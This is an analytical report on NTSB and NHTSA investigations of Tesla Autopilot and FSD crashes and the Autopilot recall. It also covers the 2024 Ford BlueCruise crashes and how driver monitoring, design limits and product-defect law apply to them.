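### The NTSB's account of the same crash

The NTSB learned of the crash when NHTSA opened its investigation, then began its own. It found no mechanical failure in either vehicle and no sign that Brown was tired or impaired, but it could not establish what had distracted him. Its report, adopted in September 2017, focused on how he had used Autopilot during the trip and what the car had allowed him to do.

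The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. In that time, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. It displayed the first warning seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never reached the louder chime. Touching the wheel ended the warnings and reset the timer. In this version of the software, the next warning could take up to five minutes to appear at highway speed, and below 45 mph there was usually none. The longest stretch without hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

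The monitoring therefore worked as Tesla had designed it, and a driver could satisfy it while hardly touching the wheel. The NTSB also saw a more basic problem. Driving is a visual task, and a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The investigators called steering-wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention and pointed to a Cadillac system, about to go on sale, that used an infrared camera to follow the driver's head. They also noted that a coming European rule would require lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and shut down after a minute.

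The other problem was that Brown was using Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic, which it could not reliably detect. US-27A has a central median, but vehicles can enter and cross the highway from side roads and driveways. Earlier in the trip, Brown had also used Autopilot on State Road 24, which has no median. Tesla's software classed State Road 24 as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph over the limit there, but it would have allowed 90 mph on US-27A, a "preferred" road. Tesla thus had much of the information it needed to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, but used it only to restrict speed.

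The NTSB identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The investigators thought he either did not know about the warnings in the manual or did not heed them. Christopher Hart, a board member, wrote in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual. He also thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to believe the car needed no attention, and that US-27A was arguably the kind of "highway" on which the manual allowed the system to be used.

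The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems limit each system to the conditions it was designed for and find a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that makers had set those limits, and to require reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation on. The mileage reports would have supplied data missing from the 40% calculation.

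### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

The NTSB investigated three more Autopilot crashes over the next few years. In January 2018, a Tesla hit a fire truck in Culver City, California, but nobody was hurt.

Two months later, Walter Huang, an Apple software engineer, died in Mountain View, California. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The car sped up from about 63 mph to 71 mph and hit a crash cushion that an earlier accident had wrecked. A game was open on Huang's phone, and the car detected no force on the steering wheel for about the last six seconds.

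Huang knew that Autopilot had trouble at this place. Four days before his death, he texted a friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Car data from two earlier commutes showed Autopilot steering left in what appeared to be the same area, and Huang, with his hands on the wheel, correcting it within two seconds. A jury or a regulator could find his inattention harder to excuse because he had better warning than any manual could give. They could also take this history as evidence that even a vivid, personal warning may not keep a driver's attention on a system that usually works.

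In this crash Autopilot did something wrong, whereas in Williston it had only failed to react. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering and Huang's distraction as parts of the probable cause, and said that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed.

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was much more like Brown's. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot struck the side of a trailer crossing a highway, and someone died again. Security video described by the NTSB shows the truck starting to cross less than four seconds before the impact, so this driver had less time than Brown. Tesla still allowed Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. The NTSB found that NHTSA had contributed to the crash by not developing the checking method the NTSB had requested after Williston.

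In February 2020, when it adopted the Mountain View report, the NTSB asked NHTSA more directly to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, "the foreseeability of driver misuse" and the ability to use the system outside its design domain posed an unreasonable risk to safety. If NHTSA found a defect, the NTSB wanted it to make Tesla fix the problem. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring that would account for foreseeable misuse, and then to require such monitoring in new Level 2 cars.

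### How Tesla and NHTSA answered

After the Culver City finding, a Tesla spokesperson quoted in E&E News' *Feds* said that the company had since adjusted the intervals between warnings and the conditions that triggered them. But Tesla rejected limiting Autopilot to certain roads. It told the NTSB that such limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

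Tesla's position has some logic, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to be in charge and ordinary cruise control also works on roads where using it is unwise. However, Tesla's manual specified which roads were suitable, and the company knew from its own design work that drivers might ignore that guidance. If the driver's responsibility settled the matter, no misuse of a Level 2 system could count against its maker, and NHTSA had rejected that view in its 2016 guidance.

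According to the American product-testing magazine Consumer Reports, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo had replied to the recommendation on driver monitoring by explaining their technology, but Tesla had not replied.

NHTSA answered the NTSB's requests in a letter that June (NHTSA, 2020). The agency wrote that Level 2 technology was meant to assist drivers, not to relieve them of responsibility, "nor to prevent the driver from committing legal violations". It had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, and it asked the NTSB to close the recommendation. It was more receptive on driver monitoring, and said it would continue its research and work with SAE International before considering further action.

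In the letter, NHTSA defended more fully its refusal to develop a way of checking design limits. It called the task "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical, and unlikely to result in changes in available technologies". A system's proper conditions include road type, speed, weather, light and traffic. Systems differ widely between makers and can change overnight with a software update. By law, a federal safety standard must be objective and practicable, and NHTSA doubted that one test could cover every system and condition. It gave the example of a system that works only on mapped roads, which inspectors could not easily test on a closed track.

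These are serious objections to a universal test, but weaker reasons not to investigate Autopilot. Investigating one company's system does not require a test that suits every other system, and Tesla's software could already recognise the road type. NHTSA said in the same letter that it could still use its defect powers if it found a dangerous trend, or an incident in which a system "did not perform as designed". The second condition would not cover a system that performs as designed while its driver looks at a phone.

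NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt replied in a February 2021 letter about NHTSA's plans for self-driving cars, *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. He called NHTSA's reliance on its defect powers "misguided because it relies on waiting for problems to occur". He also quoted NHTSA's own 2016 guidance, including the passage on distracted drivers who must retake control. In the NTSB's view, PE16-007 had not thoroughly examined how much drivers misused Autopilot, what would foreseeably happen if they kept using it on roads it wasn't designed for, or whether its driver monitoring worked.

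### A cause is easier to establish than a defect

Much of the disagreement comes from the agencies' different jobs. The NTSB could name Autopilot's design as a contributing cause on the basis of one crash, without counting failures or showing that a competitor's car would have done better. Its finding also carried little legal weight, because federal law bars the use of its accident reports in damages suits over the same accident.

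To prove a defect in court, NHTSA would have needed the significant number of failures that *Wheels* requires. In January 2017 it had one death after an unusually long distraction and a mix of other crashes. It would also have had trouble showing that Tesla's design was worse than others, since the NTSB listed Level 2 cars from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that also relied on steering-wheel force. It was also unclear which crashes counted as failures. The failure table on the form at the front of PE16-007 shows zero crashes and zero deaths, although a fatal crash had started the investigation. That would make sense if NHTSA counted only crashes in which part of the car had malfunctioned.

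The legal burden explains NHTSA's caution in 2017 better than its refusal in 2020. By 2020, the NTSB had investigated four Autopilot crashes, three of them fatal, and found in each that the driver was not properly supervising the system. NHTSA could open an investigation without proving a defect, and that was the obvious way to collect the evidence about drivers that PE16-007 lacked. The agency opened one in August 2021.

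## The Autopilot investigation and recall, 2021 to 2026

NHTSA opened its second Autopilot investigation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas using the system had hit emergency vehicles. In most of them, police, firefighters or road crews were dealing with an earlier accident when the Tesla drove into one of their stopped vehicles. The first was the Culver City fire-truck crash of January 2018. NHTSA said from the start that it would also examine how Tesla kept drivers engaged, which it had judged in 2017 mostly from the company's account of its own design work.

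NHTSA had much more information this time. In June 2021 it had issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. It also asked Tesla and twelve other carmakers for incident reports and engineering details of their Level 2 systems.

By June 2022, NHTSA had listed sixteen crashes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, which it described in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). All happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla had designed Autosteer for. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the vehicle less than one second before impact.

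In the eleven crashes with detailed car data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on. Most of these drivers did what the car required of them and still hit a parked truck or police car. By contrast, Joshua Brown, who died in the Williston crash, had hardly touched the wheel for 37 minutes.

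NHTSA also examined 191 Autopilot crashes of all kinds. It excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or because it could not reach a firm assessment. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was a driver who failed to respond or responded ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with cross traffic.

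NHTSA wrote that driver misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design makes that behaviour foreseeable. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a more intensive stage required before it can order a recall. In *Federal Safety Agency Expands Its Investigation of Tesla's Autopilot System* (Boudette, 2022), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said it was unusual for NHTSA to look at driver behaviour and that "the problem may not be a component in the vehicle".

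### Sorting 956 crashes

For EA22-002, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. It studied in detail the first 446, from January 2018 to August 2022, using event data recorders, software logs and video from the cars' cameras. The other 510 came from reports under the Standing General Order over the following year. For those, the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. They thought both sets supported similar conclusions, but the evidence from the second is weaker.

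NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks the crashes down as follows.

| How NHTSA classed the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost traction and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
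| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set aside the other 489. Those 489 included more than half of the fatal crashes and 75 crashes involving Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system.

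The frontal crashes were the most serious, with 14 deaths and at least 49 injuries. In these crashes, Autopilot met an obstacle it could not handle, the driver was not watching, and the car hit the obstacle at high speed. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. That July, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway, much as Brown's car had seven years earlier.

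In the second group of crashes, the driver had turned off Autosteer without meaning to. Turning the wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer but leaves the cruise control on, so the car holds its speed while nobody steers. In the detailed set, 43 of 55 such crashes happened less than five seconds after the override. The word "misuse" hardly fits here, since the driver may have been trying to help steer. These crashes are more like the Fiat Chrysler gearshift case, in which drivers also misunderstood what the car was doing.

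The loss-of-traction crashes happened on wet roads and other slippery surfaces, where Tesla advised against using Autopilot. The car usually left its lane almost immediately after losing traction, so even an attentive driver may have had little chance to regain control. The case for a defect here depends on Tesla letting drivers turn Autopilot on in such conditions. The argument that won *X-Cars* for General Motors applies most strongly to these crashes, because any car can skid on a wet road and NHTSA's analysis gave no comparable rate for cars without Autopilot.

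### Could an attentive driver have avoided the crash?

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed set, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in eight. It was therefore visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54%.

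Five seconds is usually enough. Suppose a driver is travelling at 70 mph, or about 102.7 feet per second, when a parked fire truck comes into view. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 22.5 ft/s², the distance she needs to stop is

$$102.7 \times 1.5 + \frac{102.7^2}{2 \times 22.5} \approx 154 + 234 = 388 \text{ ft}$$

At 70 mph the car needs 388 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 3.8 seconds, so a driver with five seconds' notice can stop in time. With three seconds' notice she would still hit the truck, but at about 41 mph. NHTSA did not dismiss the higher-speed crashes, because an attentive driver might have made even those less severe.

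NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78% the same was true of steering. The drivers had nevertheless met the car's own requirements for attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings "did not adequately ensure that drivers maintained their attention on the driving task".

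A weakness of the test is that it only looks at crashes. A driver who notices the fire truck and changes lanes does not appear in the data, and people who drive ordinary cars into parked trucks are probably not watching the road either. To show that Autopilot makes such crashes more likely, NHTSA would have needed reliable crash rates for similar driving with the system on and off.

NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's reporting system had missed, including some severe ones. Tesla's cars send crash reports over the mobile network, so they need a signal and an undamaged antenna. They also mostly report only crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record.

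The same gap affects Tesla's main defence of Autopilot. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes the company's figures for the last quarter of 2022: one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million without. Tesla said its customers were "far safer" when they could choose when to use Autopilot. But such figures usually count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. They also compare a system meant for highways with driving on all roads, including city streets, where crashes per mile are more common. Neither these figures nor NHTSA's crash reviews show whether Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than driving without it in the same conditions.

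### Tesla compared with other carmakers

NHTSA compared the designs of Level 2 systems rather than their crash rates. It looked at how much control each system took, where drivers could use it, how easily they could turn it on and how the car checked their attention. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on driver attention with a system that was easy to use almost anywhere. Light monitoring may be adequate for a system that does little or works only on mapped motorways. But Autopilot did a lot of the driving on many kinds of road, so its drivers had more opportunity to stop paying attention and faced more kinds of hazard when they did.

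NHTSA's test drivers also found that when they tried to adjust the car's path by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems they tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. Tesla's approach may discourage drivers from touching the wheel unless they want to take over completely, even though the company told them to keep their hands on it.

The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", writing that it suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much, while other makers chose words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". Christopher Hart of the NTSB had made a similar point in 2017. Under *Wheels*, the name could count against Tesla much as the camper in Chevrolet's brochure counted against General Motors.

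### What Tesla admitted in the recall

NHTSA took its tentative conclusions to Tesla on 16 October 2023. Over the next seven weeks, they met several times to discuss driver misuse, the agency's expectation of a voluntary recall and the software changes Tesla was offering. Tesla decided on 5 December to issue a recall and filed its defect report a week later.

In NHTSA's records, the subject of recall 23V-838 is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". Tesla described the defect more cautiously, saying that "in certain circumstances" the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse. It listed three ways this could lead to a collision: the driver may be unprepared to intervene, may not realise that Autosteer is off, or may not realise that it is operating where it works less well. These correspond closely to NHTSA's three groups of crashes.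 Tesla left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank.

Tesla signed a document saying that its cars had a safety defect, but it did not accept the agency's analysis. It wrote in the same document that it was acting "in the interest of resolving EA22-002" and "[w]hile not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the investigation the following April, described the agency's findings as in line with "Tesla's conclusion". That is true of the defect description but leaves out the disagreement.

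### The five parts of the remedy

In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency divided the software update into five parts.

The first dealt with drivers who didn't notice that Autosteer was off. Tesla added a setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, an accidental override cancels the cruise control along with the steering, and the car slows down enough for the driver to notice.

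The second change applied to roads other than highways, where drivers now had to be more attentive as the car approached traffic controls such as signals. Drivers could still use Autopilot on these roads. The NTSB had been asking Tesla since 2017 to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for, and the recall did not do that.

Tesla also made the car monitor drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on. It introduced a one-week suspension for drivers whose car had forced Autopilot off three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. Each forced shutdown, or strikeout, takes three strikes, so a driver would need at least nine strikes to be suspended. In the Model 3 and Model Y, Tesla enlarged the text of the attention warnings and moved it higher on the centre screen, nearer to the driver's line of sight.

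### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24-009, the same day to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of traction and five accidental overrides. The opening report, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no injuries in these crashes.

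The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types, but they don't show whether it made them rarer. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the last year of the earlier review, or about 17 a month, compared with 20 in the four and a half months after the recall. The later rate is much lower, but the counts are not comparable because the later one was preliminary and the update reached the cars gradually. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a better comparison.

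The agency tested the update at its own vehicle research centre. With the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the attention warnings began. The result doesn't cover driving with a working camera, but the recall also included older cars without a cabin camera, and a driver who wants to avoid supervision can cover the lens.

NHTSA was also concerned that drivers could avoid parts of the remedy. On cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off by default, so owners had to find it in a menu. Drivers could also turn it off while the car was moving. A driver who doesn't know that an accidental override leaves the cruise control running has little reason to look for a setting that fixes this. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

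Tesla had also released two software updates that it did not include in the recall, one to reduce hydroplaning crashes and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Both related to conditions NHTSA had raised before the recall, and the agency asked Tesla why it had left them out. If a carmaker can fix a safety defect through an ordinary update, it can avoid the notices and public record that come with a recall.

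The letter contained 17 numbered requests, many with long lists of subparts. NHTSA asked, for example, whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent and whether it had tested the changes on people. It also asked Tesla to list all current and former jobs at the company concerned with human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Most answers were due on 1 July 2024. That August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to send attachments on the updates Tesla had left out of the recall.

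Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a dealer could match that rate, but it does not measure how well the software keeps drivers attentive.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a public listing of the agency's cases, still showed the query as open after mid-March 2026, almost two years after it began, and no closing report appears to have followed. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. It also reported that redactions in federal records make it hard for the public to learn what happened.

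### The 2017 and 2024 findings side by side

NHTSA judged the same product twice, seven years apart, and came to different conclusions.

| | January 2017 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 43,781 | 2,031,220 |
| Crashes in the failure table | 0 | 467 |
| Time to react | Under three or four seconds in most crashes | Five seconds or more in 59 of 109 frontal crashes |
| View of driver misuse | Long distraction "uncommon, but foreseeable" | "Foreseeable misuse" |
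| Main evidence on the controls | Tesla's design process and the features it produced | Crash data, vehicle tests and comparison with other makers |
| Result | Closed with no defect identified | Closed after a recall |

NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable in both 2017 and 2024, so foreseeability doesn't explain why its conclusion changed. In 2017 it accepted that Tesla's countermeasures appeared to have dealt with the risk. By 2024 it knew of hundreds of crashes that Tesla's countermeasures hadn't prevented, many involving drivers who had satisfied the car's monitoring. By then the agency was measuring whether Tesla's controls worked, rather than asking whether Tesla had thought about misuse.

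NHTSA also began to define failure much more broadly. The 2017 table left out even Brown's crash. The 467 crashes in the 2024 table include many in which Autopilot worked as its engineers intended and the driver wasn't watching. The broader definition settles the question that NHTSA's 2016 guidance had left open, in the agency's favour. NHTSA did not explain the change or cite a court decision to support it.

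Because the recall followed negotiations, no judge has ruled on that idea. If Tesla had refused to recall the cars, the government would have had to show a significant number of failures in normal operation. The 467 crashes amount to about one for every 4,350 cars. That is a small fraction, but *Wheels* does not require a large one, and 13 of the crashes were fatal. Tesla's best response would probably have been to cite *X-Cars*, under which the government must show that the car made a difference if a driver's behaviour may explain a crash. NHTSA had no reliable crash rates to show this.

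The government would still have had a good answer to a claim of misuse. Tesla would have struggled to prove that it could not have foreseen inattention in drivers who kept their hands on the wheel, received few or no warnings and used Autopilot on the highways it was built for. Their inattention is much closer to what the court called ordinary abuse than to loading a truck to four times its limit.

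The settlement also did not define adequate controls. A court might have specified how quickly a car must detect that its driver has looked away, or on which roads the system must not engage. Instead, Tesla chose the changes itself, and NHTSA began to question them within five months.

### The Full Self-Driving visibility investigation

A later Tesla investigation is closer to an ordinary defect case. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver assistance that the driver must supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 in favour of cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

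NHTSA suspects that this software does not work properly. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Its analysis found that the new version might have affected only three of the nine crashes. The company also said that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been others.

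The alleged fault is therefore in the car's ability to detect its own limits. With Autopilot, NHTSA had to argue that Tesla should have expected drivers to stop watching and done more to prevent it, whereas with FSD it can point to a warning function that fails whatever the driver is doing. Tesla can still reply that an attentive driver would have noticed the glare and taken over, so misuse may come up here too, but the agency can show that something failed without relying on it.

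In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, covering 3.2 million cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reported that the agency was looking into six more crashes that might be related. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla a new list of questions. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the list included a demand for an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla asked for more time on eight of the questions, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those answers to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since then.

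## The 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise already had two usage controls that the NTSB had wanted from Tesla since 2017. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode worked only on limited-access highways that Ford had approved and mapped. Even so, in early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise drove into stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

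The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph. If the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. It then adds stronger alerts and finally brakes. A 0.2-second look at the road restarts the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look back for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without ever getting an alert. His eyes would be on the road 4% of the time. At 70 mph, the car covers almost 500 feet during each look away.

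### San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired. The road was straight and lit, so the Ford's driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it at his speed. A driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

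The Ford warned its driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, the monitor recorded three looks at the screen, lasting 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, each followed by a look at the road, lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He watched the road for only one second in total, but each look at it restarted the count of time spent looking away, and the software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

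Each of the two earlier alerts meant he had looked away for either five or eight seconds. The NTSB added the four seconds at the end and calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Yet none of his last three looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, which was true by the car's measure.

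### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through a work zone on Interstate 95, where the speed limit was 45 mph. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. Both men died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out of his car.

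The woman had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB divided by 1.2 to convert this to a level for whole blood, then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams an hour:

$$\frac{0.126}{1.2} + 3.5 \times 0.01 \approx 0.14 \qquad \frac{0.126}{1.2} + 3.5 \times 0.025 \approx 0.19$$

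Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Another test found the active chemical in cannabis, but could not show how recently she had used it.

The car alerted her once, 26 seconds before the impact. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her eyes on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the monitor's camera two seconds before the crash shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

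Investigators had a test driver look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan. Whether the phone was upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking through the windshield. The camera sits below the phone and cannot capture what is between the wheel and the windshield.

The NTSB thought she probably held the phone there to avoid alerts. That is plausible, since she had just received one, but investigators could not interview her or examine the phone. People may also hold a phone there because it is easy to see. Her reason could matter in court, because a deliberate attempt to avoid alerts is easier to call gross abuse than a careless habit is.

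### Why neither car braked

Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control does not respond to any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph cutoff.

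Automatic emergency braking has no such cutoff, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current cameras and radar to recognise a stopped car with enough confidence to trigger braking at night and at highway speed. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5.

The driver's attention was therefore the only reliable protection against a stopped car at night between 65 and 80 mph, yet Ford allowed hands-free driving at those speeds. False braking is dangerous, but that doesn't explain why Ford had to allow hands-free driving above the speed at which cruise control no longer reacts to stopped vehicles.

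### Driver and design in the same finding

In both crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the car's design as a contributing factor. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". It also found that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

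In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed the driver's alcohol use, possibly made worse by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. It faulted the driver for speeding, but also faulted Ford, whose "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise had "permitted excessive speed". A manufacturer can be at fault for a system that keeps a car at an excessive speed even when the driver is also at fault for speeding.

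The NTSB used the word "misuse" only for the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver looked away too much, but he responded to each alert as the car required. His case is harder for Ford because the company had set how much inattention its system would allow.

The NTSB criticised the driver monitor in separate findings but did not mention it in either probable cause. In the 2018 Mountain View crash, by contrast, it had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor.

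### Can monitoring keep drivers attentive?

Laboratory experiments suggest that a 0.2-second look at the road is too short to count as attention. The NTSB cites a 2019 study by Wolfe and colleagues, who showed people brief clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed almost half a second. In a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet highway at night also has little reason to expect a stopped car.

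Looking at a screen also slows drivers' reactions afterward. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a driving simulator where hazards appeared only after drivers looked back at the road. After looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no crashes. The participants were driving manually, so the study does not measure any further effect of automation.

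The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has worked with other researchers on four-week field trials of people driving with partial automation. Reagan and colleagues reported in 2021 and 2025 that drivers used phones and other devices more with the automation on than when driving manually. In the 2025 trial, which had three groups of drivers, a newer system that steered for longer stretches also led to considerably more device use than an older one from the same carmaker. The NTSB's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

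Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers adapt to reminders from a system that required hands on the wheel. On average, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some of these may have been false alarms, since a sensor that measures turning force can miss a light grip. Still, warnings this frequent suggest that drivers put their hands back on the wheel when reminded and then take them off again.

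A better driver-monitoring system would detect some of what Ford's missed. The NTSB compared Ford's system with the criteria of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme.

| | Ford's monitor in 2024 | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
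| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds of looking away from the road are well over the 10-second limit, although a two-second look at the road in between would have restarted the count. These criteria show that better monitoring is feasible now, but a court judging a 2022 car would also ask what was feasible when Ford sold it. The Euro NCAP protocol that the NTSB cites dates from October 2025.

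Even a perfect eye tracker cannot detect what a driver is thinking. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which drivers saw a hazard ahead but did not act because they expected the car to respond. Monitoring can therefore reduce visible distraction, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's attention. A federal standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require it to prevent collisions with stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, day or night, and at least to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that a car at 74 mph could slow to about 39 mph before impact if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to one study of crash data, that reduction in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

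### What the NTSB asked for

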